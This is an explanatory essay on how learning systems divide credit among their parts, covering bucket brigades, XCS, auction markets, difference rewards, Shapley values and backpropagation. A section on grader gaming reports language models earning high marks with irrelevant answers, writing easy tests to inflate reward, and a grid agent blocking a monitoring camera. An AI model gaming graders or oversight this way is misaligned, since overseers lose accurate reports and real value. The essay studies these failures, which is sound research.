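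Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing such results. They rebuilt Hayek4, the latest version at the time, and wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". When they installed a known set of five good agents by hand, the system built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and stacks of 30 within 1,000. It typically stopped improving at stacks of 5 when it had to discover agents for itself.

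The contrast suggests that the payments could sustain a good team but the system couldn't assemble one. Allowing agents to create new agents slowed even the installed team, probably because newcomers always won the auctions by slightly outbidding the existing agents. But this is limited evidence against Baum's design, because the rebuilt version differed from the original. It allowed one rule per agent instead of several, paid a fixed reward whatever the size of the problem, and used an extra learning method to update bids.

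The same researchers ran the system on a small maze in which two positions looked identical but required opposite moves. The agents could store one bit of memory. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to set the bit before reaching either position, and the population had shrunk from a peak of 1,000 or more agents to 8. Every agent's bid had converged on the reward of 100, but their wealth ranged from about 104 to about 951. Wealth was therefore a poor measure of an agent's contribution, and in Hayek it affects which agents can have offspring.

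On some runs, one agent set the memory bit to 1 and a later agent set it back to 0. The first change was still needed, because the agent that moved north acted only when the bit was 1, and the run would have stalled otherwise. A better-designed neighbour would have made the first agent's work unnecessary.

### Fitness from accuracy

*Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (Wilson, 1995) addressed over-general rules more directly. In Wilson's system, XCS, each rule predicts the payoff its action will bring. A rule's chance of reproducing depends on how accurate its predictions are rather than how large its payoffs are.

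Bull explains the calculation. After each payoff, the system moves the rule's prediction a fraction of the way towards the actual amount, and updates a running average of its errors, ε. If ε is below a tolerance ε₀, the rule's accuracy is 1. Otherwise it is

accuracy = α (ε₀ / ε)^ν

where α and ν are constants that control how sharply accuracy falls. The system then divides each rule's accuracy by the total for all the rules that proposed the same action, and gradually adjusts the rule's fitness towards the result.

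The rule that always chooses action 0 does badly on this measure. Its prediction settles around 1504, but the payoff is either 3000 or 8, so it's wrong by about 1496 every time. With a tolerance of 10, and both constants set to 1 for simplicity, its accuracy is 10/1496, or about 0.007. The correct rule for input 1 predicts 1000 and gets 1000, so its accuracy is 1.

A rule that chooses action 0 on input 1 and predicts a payoff of 8 is also perfectly accurate, so it survives. This does no harm, because the system chooses between actions by their predicted payoffs and so prefers the action with a predicted payoff of 1000. Earlier systems used strength to decide both which rules reproduce and which action to take. XCS uses accuracy for the first decision and predicted payoff for the second.

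Basing fitness on accuracy wouldn't by itself remove P, because P's income is exactly 50 on every run and a prediction of 50 would be perfect. XCS avoids the problem because, like ZCS, it has no list of messages between rules, so P can't be treated as B's supplier. Kovacs concludes that accuracy-based fitness appears to have several significant advantages over strength-based fitness, and Bull found by the early 2000s that XCS had largely replaced ZCS.

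### Second-price auctions

Holland and Baum had no proof that their markets would produce the best behaviour for the whole system when each agent pursued its own profit. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this for a particular kind of auction.

They start from the problem that agents may bid too little. In Holland's system, a bid is a fixed fraction of strength, so B can't underpay A. But if agents learn their own bids and the winner pays what it bid, B does best by bidding almost nothing when it has no close rival, and A then gets almost nothing for its work. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so in a single auction it does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it.

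Chang and colleagues join these auctions into a chain. An agent that wins the right to act makes a profit of

reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

where γ is a discount on later payments. This creates a new version of credit from nothing. If the two highest bids at the next step are 100 and 60, the earlier agent receives 100 but the later agent pays only 60, and the other 40 comes from nowhere. The solution in the paper is to give every agent a clone that can perform the same action. Identical agents value the world equally, so if both bid truthfully, the highest and second-highest bids are the same.

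The main theorem is that such a market is in a Nash equilibrium when every agent bids the total future reward that the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own bid. With these bids, the agent whose action is best for the system always wins. An agent like P that changes nothing wouldn't win, because its action would only delay the reward, and the discount makes a delayed reward worth less.

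The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In an example from Chang and colleagues, two agents whose actions are worth 1 and 2 to the system bid 100 and 0. The first wins, pays the second-highest bid, 0, and gains 1. The second would have to bid more than 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for an action worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The system earns 1, but would earn 2 without the first agent, so that agent makes a profit even though its contribution is −1.

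Adding clones makes this less likely but doesn't by itself remove the bad equilibrium. If all the other agents, including the clone, bid 0, the overbidder still pays nothing. But if each agent and its clone use the same bidding rule, as they do in one of the paper's experiments, the clone also bids 100. The winner then pays 100 for an action worth 1, and learning should quickly lower the bid.

A simple test showed why clones and conserving credit both matter. The agents had to move along a row of six positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. None of the markets without clones found the best policy. In markets that didn't conserve credit, the agent that moved left came to outbid the agent that moved right, toward the reward. The market that learned fastest had clones and conserved credit exactly, by passing on only the second-highest bid.

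The method also worked on a larger problem, in which agents learned to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could recognise them. They averaged a score of 0.933 out of 1. More recently, the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes market-like rules for coordinating groups of AI agents.

In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the agents had fixed skills from the start and learned only how much to bid. The theorem is also about bids and doesn't cover the invention of new agents, which is where the rebuilt Hayek machine got stuck.

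## Which ways of sharing credit stop free riding, and why do they not stop gaming?

Difference rewards and Shapley values stop free riding because they give no credit to a part that never adds anything to the reward. Equal shares don't stop it, and purely local rewards stop it only if someone has designed a good score for each part. None of these rules stops gaming, because a part that fools the grader does raise the reward, and an accurate rule gives it credit for doing so.

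### Four ways to divide a reward

Suppose a team of planetary rovers earns a reward of 100 for photographing a dark crater. Rover A has the camera and rover B has the lamp, so the photograph requires both. Rover P drives elsewhere and contributes nothing. Researchers test learning methods on similar tasks. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes one in which a site counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it.

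The simplest rule gives every part an equal share:

credit of part i = R / n

where n is the number of parts. It needs to know only R and n. Each rover gets 33.3, including P. Giving every part the whole reward has the same fault, and *MarsRL* (2025) points out that in a team of language models it would reward a checker for reporting errors that don't exist, provided the final answer is right.

A local reward scores each part on what it does itself:

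credit of part i = rᵢ

Someone has to design rᵢ, which is difficult. If the rovers earn a point per metre, and P drives 60 metres while A and B drive 20 each, P earns more than the other two together. Awarding 50 points for reaching the crater would solve the problem with P, but A would then also earn 50 on days when B's lamp was broken and the team earned nothing.

As in the bicycle workshop, a difference reward gives each part credit equal to its contribution, R(with i) − R(without i). Calculating it requires an estimate of what the team would have earned without each part. There is no photograph if either A or B is missing, so each gets 100, while P gets 0. The credits add up to 200, twice the reward. This does no harm if each part uses its credit only as a learning signal, but in a bucket brigade, where credit works like money, it would create credit from nothing.

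Shapley values, which take their name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, do add up to the reward. Imagine that the parts join the team one at a time, and that each gets the reward its arrival adds. Its Shapley value is the average over every possible order of joining:

credit of part i = average of [R(earlier parts and i) − R(earlier parts)]

Three rovers can join in six orders. The photograph becomes possible when the second of A and B arrives, which is A in three orders and B in the other three, so A and B get 50 each and P gets 0. But the rule requires the reward for every possible team, which means 8 teams for three parts and more than a million for 20. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which trains teams of language models, instead removes one agent at a time, partly to avoid evaluating so many teams.

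### What happens when there is a spare

If rover A2, which has the same camera as A, is also at the crater, the photograph needs B and either A or A2.

| Rule | Needs to know | Credit for A, B, P | Credit for A, A2, B, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | R and the number of parts | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Local rewards (50 for reaching the crater) | A separate score for each part | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 50, 0 |
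| Difference rewards | R without each part | 100, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 100, 0 |
| Shapley values | R for every possible team | 50, 50, 0 | 16.7, 16.7, 66.7, 0 |

Difference rewards now fail because either camera can replace the other, just as either Ana or Ben could fix the puncture. Each camera gets zero credit, the same as P, although the team needs at least one of them. If the system removed every part with zero credit at once, R would fall to 0. It would be safer to remove one part at a time and recalculate the credit, since A's would rise to 100 once A2 was gone.

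*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* treats an agent with a zero or negative value as redundant or harmful on that attempt. But a spare can matter on another attempt. Suppose each camera independently fails on one day in ten. A2 then saves the photograph on the 9 percent of days when A fails and A2 works, so its average difference reward is 9. Averaging over many attempts can therefore restore some credit to a spare if the other part sometimes fails.

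Shapley values work better here because they also take into account teams that lack one of the cameras. B completes the team when it joins, unless it joins before both cameras, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders. B therefore gets two thirds of the reward and the cameras split the rest. P still gets nothing, however many copies of it there are.

### Credit that rises when the reward rises

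A rule for sharing credit also has to steer each part towards behaviour that helps the team. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, gave a precise condition for this. Take one part, hold the others' starting states fixed, and change what the part does. The system is "factored" if, for every such change,

sign of the change in the part's credit = sign of the change in R

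The part's credit rises exactly when the whole system's reward R rises. So a part that learns to increase its own credit also increases R, given what the other parts are doing.

Difference rewards meet the condition because the second term, R without the part, doesn't depend on what the part does. The part can therefore change its credit only by changing R. Wolpert and Tumer proved that any credit that increases with R when the other parts' states are fixed also meets the condition.

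Equal shares meet the condition, since a third of R rises whenever R does, so the condition is not enough to stop free riding. It concerns changes in a part's credit, while a free rider benefits from the amount it receives. P gets 33.3 whatever it does. If each rover only compares the results of its own actions, P learns nothing from this constant credit, which does little harm. If parts with more credit gain more influence, as rules did in classifier systems, P becomes more influential.

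Shapley values stop P from growing but can break the condition. Suppose rover A could fit a flash to its camera. The flash would let A take a poor photograph worth 60 without B, but it would lower the value of the photograph they take together from 100 to 90. A's Shapley value would rise from 50 (the average of 0 and 100) to 75 (the average of 60 and 90), so A's credit would rise by 25 while the team's reward fell by 10. A's difference reward would correctly fall, from 100 to 90.

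So requiring credits to always add up to R conflicts with requiring them to always point each part in the right direction. Holmstrom found a related conflict in human partnerships, which share out exactly what they produce.

Local rewards can break the condition more badly. Wolpert and Tumer describe a simulated communication network in which each router sent its packets by the shortest path, ignoring any congestion this caused elsewhere. Routers that learned from approximate difference rewards achieved significantly better throughput, even though only the shortest-path routers had perfect information.

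Giving every part the whole reward already meets the condition, but Wolpert and Tumer argue that difference rewards justify the extra calculation because they are easier to learn from. In a large team, almost all the variation in R comes from what the other parts do, so a part can barely detect the effect of its own action. Subtracting the reward the team would have received without that part removes much of this noise while preserving the effect of the part's own action.

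### The bar experiment

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem. In the original problem, which *Shedding light on El Farol* analyses mathematically, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. In the new version, 168 simulated agents each chose one of seven nights to go to a bar, and chose again every week. The reward for a night with x people was

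w × x × e^(−x/6)

where w is a weight for that night. This reward is highest with six people and falls towards zero when the bar is empty or very crowded. The week's reward was the total for the seven nights. In one set of runs, all the nights counted equally, and in another, only one night counted.

Each agent kept an estimate of the credit it would get on each night, and adjusted the estimate after each visit. The learning method was the same throughout, but the researchers compared three kinds of credit:

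- Team reward gave every agent the whole week's reward.
- Uniform division split each night's reward equally among the agents who went that night.
- The difference reward gave each agent the week's reward minus what it would have been if that agent had stayed at home.

| Credit | Weeks to converge when one night counts | Weeks to converge when all nights count | Weekly reward in a typical run at week 2,000, all nights counting |
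|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | About 250 | Under 220 | 13.05 |
| Team reward | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Uniform division | Poor, and worse over time | Poor, and worse over time | 3.25 |

The results are averages over 50 runs, except in the last column. Wolpert and colleagues give the times for the difference reward only as ratios. Team reward took 5 times as long as the difference reward when one night counted, and more than 30 times as long when all nights counted.

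With 168 agents and room for only 42 if each night has its ideal attendance, the best arrangement is for six agents to go on each of six nights and the other 132 to crowd into the seventh. The difference reward produced exactly this arrangement in the typical run, while uniform division spread the agents evenly and made every night too crowded.

On a night with six agents and a weight of 1, the formula gives a reward of 2.21. If a seventh agent joins, the reward falls to 2.18. Uniform division gives the newcomer a seventh of this, or 0.31, far more than the almost zero it would get on the crowded night. This is internal reward capture, because the newcomer gets credit of 0.31 for a contribution of about −0.03. The difference reward gives it −0.03, so it does better to stay on the crowded night.

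Uniform division looks fair, and its credits add up exactly to the total reward, so the total must rise if every agent's credit rises at once. But agents change their behaviour one at a time, and each can gain at the others' expense.

The experiment suited difference rewards unusually well. The researchers knew the formula for R, so they could calculate what would have happened without an agent instead of running another simulation. Each agent needed to know only the attendance on the night it chose. The researchers could also ignore how one agent's choice affected the later choices of others, because those effects were small. Wolpert and Tumer also built a version in which some agents had to follow a leader to the bar. In that version, results were poor when the difference reward started from wrong guesses about which others each agent affected.

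Later tests have had more mixed results. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), teams of simulated rovers always learned good behaviour when they received exact difference rewards. When the system had to learn to estimate the reward, it did equally well with three rovers but less well with larger teams. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) trained simulated cars to crash into a self-driving car to find its weaknesses. Credit based on removing one car at a time was largely better than a shared reward, but only a "mild win" over local rewards, and the results varied between trained agents. Local rewards may have worked well because it is usually obvious which car was in a crash.

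### Exact credit for fooling the grader

A perfect credit rule would give each part exactly its contribution to R. This would eliminate internal reward capture by definition, but the gap between R and V would remain.

In the earlier example, rovers A and B take a photograph that earns 100 and is worth 100 to the scientists. Suppose the system also has a part F, a program that sharpens the edges in the photograph. F adds no information about the crater, but the automatic grader mistakes sharp edges for detail and adds 40 points. R is now 140 and V is still 100. Without F, R would be 100, so F's difference reward is 40. Its Shapley value is also 40 if the trick adds 40 points whichever other parts are present. Unlike P, F isn't a free rider, and the credit rule correctly measures what it adds to R.

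The general reason is simple. Let E be the grader's error, so that R = V + E. A part's difference reward then has two components:

credit of part i = [V(with i) − V(without i)] + [E(with i) − E(without i)]

F contributes 0 points of real work and 40 points of error to R. A rule that uses only R can't separate the two, so it gives F the same credit as it would for 40 points of real work. Shapley values have the same limitation because they are averages of differences in R.

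This can lead the system to give up real work. Suppose part H cleans the camera lens, which adds 30 points to both R and V, but the rover has enough power for only F or H.

| Choice | R | V | Exact credit for the added part |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, which fools the grader | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| H, which cleans the lens | 130 | 130 | 30 |

Exact credit favours F, and the scientists lose 30 points of real value.

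More accurate credit also makes the system reach this result faster. Suppose the other rovers in a large team make the total reward vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 50. With a shared reward, the system would need about 200 days with each option before F's 10-point advantage was twice its standard error. If difference rewards removed all of that variation, one day with each would be enough. The system would learn to choose H faster in the same way if H's real contribution were 50 rather than 30.

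Wolpert and Tumer's theory takes the designers' reward for the whole system as given and describes how to make the parts increase it, so F doesn't contradict the theory. Stopping F requires changing that reward, for example by using a grader that compares the photograph with the original image.

### Can poor credit assignment slow gaming down?

The 200-day calculation suggests that noisy credit should delay gaming, but it should also delay useful learning. In the bar experiment, agents given team reward eventually reached the same optimum as agents given difference rewards, but could take 30 times as long or more. If the bar's reward had contained a loophole, they would probably have found that later too. This kind of noise can postpone gaming, but it is an inefficient way to do so and doesn't remove the incentive.

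Two experiments with language models provide more direct evidence, although they changed how credit spread over the steps of a task rather than the parts of a system. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems, using a second model to grade each step. A step's credit is usually the sum of its own grade and all later grades. They replaced the sum with the lowest grade from that step onwards, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one.

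Suppose a solution contains three planning steps with grades of 0.9, followed by a wrong step with a grade of −0.5. The usual method sums the grades, which gives the first step a credit of 2.2, so the model learns to plan more. The new method uses the lowest grade, which gives the first step a credit of −0.5. In the experiment, summed credit made training collapse at step 25, and the model learned to produce planning steps without solving the problem. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. With the lowest-grade rule, the score rose to 49.3.

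The model still began gaming the grader at step 270, giving irrelevant answers such as "Thank you" that received high marks. Cheng and colleagues call this "inevitable" when training relies only on a learned grader of this type. They got a stable run and a score of 53.3 by also checking final answers against the correct ones on a tenth of the problems. Checking the same share of answers didn't prevent the collapse when credit was summed, so both the checks and the change in how credit was shared mattered.

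*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the lowest-grade rule among the remedies for reward hacking. But the rule isn't a pure test of credit assignment, because it also changes the system's objective from maximising the sum of the grades to maximising the lowest one.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the rewards the same and changing only how far back credit goes. In its coding task, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they were too simple to be useful, and another if the program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both rewards, while MONA credits it only with the first.

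For example, suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9, but the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary credit for writing the tests is 1.5 if they are thorough and 1.9 if they are easy, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the credit is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the model never saw. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better programs. Ordinary training assigned credit more accurately with respect to R, because easy tests did lead to more reward later, and MONA worked because it was designed to ignore that connection.

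Less accurate credit assignment can reduce gaming, but only if it withholds credit for the later reward that an action could manipulate. MONA does this for early actions and relies instead on an overseer's judgement of whether they look useful. Adding random noise or splitting the reward equally would not have the same effect, because neither would single out the easy tests.

In a second task, an agent in a simple grid world earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which raises its score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues found that gaming became more likely as credit reached further back. But when the overseer's judgements were noisy, the agent couldn't do the task at all if credit didn't reach back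 far enough. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task without gaming when credit reached back an intermediate number of steps.

An agent trained this way won't learn good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. It also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

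## Does gradient descent give credit to a part that contributes nothing?

On average it doesn't. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern neural networks, changes each part of a network in proportion to how much a small change to that part would affect the network's error, so a part with no effect gets no credit. But if the system has to estimate these effects from random trials, a useless part can be strengthened by chance and stay that way for a long time. Gradient descent also gives full credit to a part that lowers the measured error in a way nobody wanted.

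### Backpropagation as credit assignment

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, produces a number (its activity), and sends that number to other units through connections. Each connection multiplies the number by a weight. During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and gradient descent changes every weight by

change in weight = −η × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)

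where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. A weight therefore goes up if raising it would reduce the loss, goes down if raising it would increase the loss, and stays the same if it makes no difference. These weight updates are the network's form of credit.

Testing each weight separately would take at least one extra run per weight. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives in a single backward pass. John Wentworth (2018), in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, explains it with a program of three steps: a = √x, then b = 1 − 1/(a + 1), then c = ln b. If x is 4, then a is 2, b is 0.667 and c is −0.405. The backward pass starts from the result:

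1. A tiny increase in b raises c by 1/b, or 1.5, times as much.
2. A tiny increase in a raises b by 1/(a + 1)², or 0.111, times as much, so it raises c by 1.5 × 0.111 = 0.167 times as much.
3. A tiny increase in x raises a by 1/(2√x), or 0.25, times as much, so it raises c by 0.167 × 0.25 = 0.042 times as much.

Each line multiplies the previous answer by one new factor. This is the chain rule from calculus. In a network, the same multiplication runs backwards from the loss through every layer.

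### A unit that nothing uses

Suppose a network has a single input, fixed at 1, and two units. Unit 1 has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so it adds 6 to the output. Unit 2 has an incoming weight of 4 but an outgoing weight of 0, so it is active but adds nothing. The output is 6 and the target is 10, so the error is −4. The loss is half the squared error, or 8.

For an outgoing weight, the derivative is the error times the unit's activity. For an incoming weight, it is the error times the outgoing weight times the input. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent gives:

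| Weight | Old value | Derivative of the loss | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, incoming | 2 | −4 × 3 = −12 | 2.12 |
| Unit 1, outgoing | 3 | −4 × 2 = −8 | 3.08 |
| Unit 2, incoming | 4 | −4 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
| Unit 2, outgoing | 0 | −4 × 4 = −16 | 0.16 |

Unit 2's incoming weight doesn't change, because nothing downstream depends on it. Its outgoing weight gets the largest update of the four, even though the unit had contributed nothing to the output. The output was too low, and connecting unit 2 raises it. After the update, the output is 7.17 and the loss is 4.0. Without unit 2, the output would be 6.53 and the loss 6.0, so the unit now contributes.

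If the right answer had been 6, the outgoing weight would have stayed at 0. If it had been 2, the weight would have become −0.16, and unit 2 would have helped by lowering the output. Over many training examples, these updates add up or cancel. A unit that is equally active when the output is 4 too low and when it is 4 too high gets no net update, so its outgoing weight grows only if its activity is related to the errors.

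Eurisko's H59 rose because its name was in the list of discoverers, whether or not the conjecture had needed it. Backpropagation assigns credit through the arithmetic that produced the output, not from a list of names. Unit 2 can enter that arithmetic only through a nonzero outgoing weight, and then its activity does change the output. A rule that credited units in proportion to their activity would have given unit 2 twice as much credit as unit 1, since unit 2's activity is 4 and unit 1's is 2. In an ordinary network, units also can't modify the code that calculates the updates, which in this respect resembles the part of Eurisko that Lenat eventually locked.

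### A unit that switches on at random

Backpropagation needs a formula that connects each weight to the loss. A boat-racing game gives a score but no such formula, so reinforcement learning often uses a policy gradient instead. The system acts partly at random and then changes its parameters according to the reward. In the classic version, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, each parameter changes by

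η × R × (derivative of the log-probability of the action taken)

If a parameter θ sets a unit's probability of being on to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's state with respect to θ is 1 − p when the unit is on and −p when it is off.

Now suppose the unit is irrelevant. It is on half the time, and the reward is always 1. We set η to 1 and hold p at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

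| Rule | Each run with the unit on | Each run with the unit off | Expected total after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for presence | +1 | 0 | +50 |
| Policy gradient | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The result holds however often the unit is on. If p is 0.9, the unit gains 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which again adds up to zero. A unit therefore can't gain just by being on more often.

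If the unit does affect the reward, the expected change per run is

p(1 − p) × (average reward when on − average reward when off)

The second factor is the unit's contribution, so on average the policy gradient moves the unit in the same direction as a difference reward would. If the reward were 1 with the unit on and 0 with it off, the parameter would increase by about 25 over 100 runs.

Unlike the unit in this example, H59 had the advantage of adding its name only to good conjectures. A similar unit would be on mostly when the reward was going to be high anyway. Suppose half the runs are easy, with a reward of 1, and half are hard, with a reward of 0. The unit is on in 90 percent of the easy runs and 10 percent of the hard ones, but it has no effect on the reward. The average reward is then 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.1 when it is off, so the unit looks very useful. A rule that credited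 the unit with the reward from every run in which it was on would give it a total of about 45 over 100 runs. The policy gradient still gives it nothing on average, because it compares what the unit did with how likely the unit was to do it in that situation. In easy runs the gains and losses cancel as before, and in hard runs there is no reward to multiply.

### Noise, baselines and drift

A unit can drift even when its expected change is zero. Over 100 runs, the irrelevant unit will rarely be on exactly 50 times, and its net change has a standard deviation of 5.

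Most systems reduce this noise with a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward that they subtract from the actual reward before each update. If the reward is always 1 and the baseline is 1, the difference is zero and the unit doesn't change. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because a constant reward adds nothing on average.

A baseline removes only the predictable portion of the reward. Suppose other parts of the system make the reward vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Over 100 runs, the irrelevant unit's total would have a standard deviation of about 500 without a baseline, and 50 with a baseline of 100. The remaining noise comes from the other parts.

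The baseline also mustn't depend on the action that the system is judging. If a faulty baseline were 0 when the unit was on and 1 when it was off, a constant reward of 1 would add 0.5 in each run with the unit on and subtract nothing in runs with it off. Over 100 runs, the unit would gain about 25 without contributing anything, which would be internal reward capture.

The calculations so far held p fixed, but in training every update changes it. With a learning rate of 1, no baseline and a reward that is always 1, one run with the irrelevant unit on raises its chance of being on from 50 to 62 percent. Five such runs in a row raise it to 83 percent. Each one makes the next more likely, so the probability of five in a row is about 13 percent, compared with 3 percent for five heads from a fair coin. Five runs in a row with the unit off are equally likely and lower its chance of being on to 17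 percent.

The expected change in θ is still zero at each point, so on average training doesn't push the unit towards being on or off. Once the unit is on 99 percent of the time, each run with it on adds only 0.01 to θ, and a run with it off, which would subtract 0.99, happens about once in a hundred runs. If training ends before such a run, the unit stays mostly on even though it contributes nothing. Real learning rates are usually much smaller, which slows the drift.

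This differs from H59's case because chance is equally likely to push a unit either way. In a network with 1,000 such units, about 270 would have drifted to 83 or 17 percent after five runs, roughly half to each. A unit's strong tendency is therefore little evidence that it ever contributed to the reward.

### Prices that equal marginal value

Wentworth's post goes on to compare backpropagation with a supply chain. Company A makes ethylene from natural gas, company B makes plastic from ethylene, and company C makes food boxes from plastic. Each company is too small to affect prices, and each buys more of its input until one further unit would cost as much as it brings in. At that point

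price of input = price of output × extra output from one more unit of input

Suppose, using invented figures, that a box sells for 1 and one more unit of plastic makes 10 boxes. A unit of plastic then costs 10. If one more unit of ethylene makes 0.8 units of plastic, ethylene costs 8. If one more unit of gas makes 0.5 units of ethylene, gas costs 4. Backpropagation does the same multiplication, with a derivative in place of each good's price.

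Unit 2's incoming weight gets no update, just as a company earns nothing from a by-product nobody can use. A company that resells plastic unchanged also makes no profit. In the bucket brigade, by contrast, rule P received half of rule B's payment for a message that B didn't need. If the price had equaled the message's marginal value, P would have received nothing for it.

Wentworth limits the exact match to competitive markets in equilibrium. He describes a market outside equilibrium as an unusual variant of gradient descent that uses local information to move generally "downhill". Even in equilibrium, the order in which prices affect each other doesn't always match the order of the calculation, though it matches directly if the final product has a fixed price.

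His supply chain has one company at each stage, but *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extends the result to markets with many goods at once. Agents in this design bid only for the goods they need, whereas the winning agent in Baum's Hayek machine had to buy the whole world. Once we know who supplies whom, passing the consumers' bids backwards through the chain gives every price.

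They also show that a market can perform the same calculation as a standard neural network, with each layer acting as an agent that buys the activities of the layer before it. The match covers only the forward calculation. The market learns by moving wealth between agents whose weights stay fixed, so the zero credit for unit 2 doesn't automatically carry over to it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that trying out agents blindly is less efficient than a search guided by gradients, and that nobody has yet shown when their markets converge.

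A later post by one of the two, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, closes this gap for a simple chain by letting each company adjust its own production method. If every company makes small changes that increase its own profit at current prices, those changes are identical to the weight updates of backpropagation. The post matches prices with the derivatives for activities, not weights. A company that already runs its machines as profitably as possible has no reason to adjust them, but its plastic still has a price.

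The same post gives a market version of the policy gradient, in which the baseline is the average price a seller receives. Suppose a seller sends half its goods to a buyer who pays 12 and half to one who pays 8. The average is 10, so the first buyer offers a premium of 2 and the second a premium of −2, and the seller shifts goods to the first. If both pay 10, neither offers a premium and the seller has no reason to change. This case corresponds to the irrelevant unit with an accurate baseline.

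The comparison can mislead readers into thinking that units bargain. Chang and colleagues compare policy gradients to a command economy, because all the credit comes from one central objective. They also point out that the weights of a network trained by backpropagation have no separate objectives. A unit in an ordinary network can't inflate a bid as an agent in their auctions could, because the backward pass calculates the unit's credit.

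### Neurons that learn for themselves

An older line of research gave each unit its own objective. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) proposed that a neuron is a "hedonist" that seeks excitation and avoids inhibition. He reasoned by treating neurons as equivalent to people and borrowing Aristotle's view that people aim at happiness. He conceded that this reasoning was not rigorous and relied on experiments to support the proposal.

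The mechanism, which doesn't involve feelings, operates for up to about a second after a neuron fires, when further input can change its connections. If more excitation arrives, the excitatory connections that made the neuron fire become stronger. If inhibition arrives, the inhibitory connections that were active at the time become stronger, so the neuron is less likely to fire in the same circumstances again.

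The neuron's reward in this theory is its own input, which may have nothing to do with the animal's success. Two neurons that excited each other could strengthen their connections without doing anything useful. Klopf explained the progress of epilepsy similarly, suggesting that a damaged area bombards healthy tissue with excitation or inhibition, and that the tissue adapts by becoming overactive or underactive. If he was right, epilepsy would be a biological case of parts gaining strength from signals that didn't depend on their usefulness.

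Klopf's theory therefore requires wiring that connects a neuron's excitation with the animal's needs. He thought the limbic system and hypothalamus provided this by exciting or inhibiting the brain's control centre according to whether its decisions kept the body in balance. Neuroscientists have since found synapses that undergo lasting changes only if a pulse of a chemical such as dopamine arrives within about ten seconds. This suggests a reward signal separate from a neuron's ordinary input, which Klopf had not assumed.

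The computer scientist Andrew Barto gave his units such a signal. *Democratic Reinforcement* describes his "self-interested" elements, whose only information is feedback that the environment broadcasts to all of them. They can't gain by exciting each other, because every element's reward is the reward of the whole system. But the signal is noisy, because it reflects what all the units did together. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) finds that this makes broadcasting a reward to REINFORCE units impractical for deep networks, and proposes a different signal for the hidden units, those between the input and the output. *Giving Up Control* (2020) likewise models neurons as agents that each maximise their own interest, and argues that no neuron or group of neurons should control the others.

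*A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) adapts Holland's bucket brigade to neural networks. Units compete in small groups, and only the winner in each group becomes active. Each connection that carries a signal forward passes a small fraction of its weight (0.5 percent in the experiments) to the connections that activated its sending unit one step earlier. Useful output brings in new weight from outside, and weight leaks away at the input units. Every calculation uses only recent, local information, so the network needs no backward pass.

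This design can support a free rider. Suppose unit J wins its competition with an input of 3 from unit A and 1 from unit P, while its nearest rival has an input of 2. J would win without P, but the algorithm still divides what J passes back in proportion to the two inputs, so P's connection gets a quarter of it. If J's outgoing connection has a weight of 4, P's connection receives 0.005 per step and gives up 0.005, so its weight holds steady. If rewards raise J's outgoing weight to 8 and keep it there, P's connection grows from 1 to 2 while A's grows from 3 to 6. Backpropagation would give P's connection no credit here, because a small change in P's signal would not change the result.

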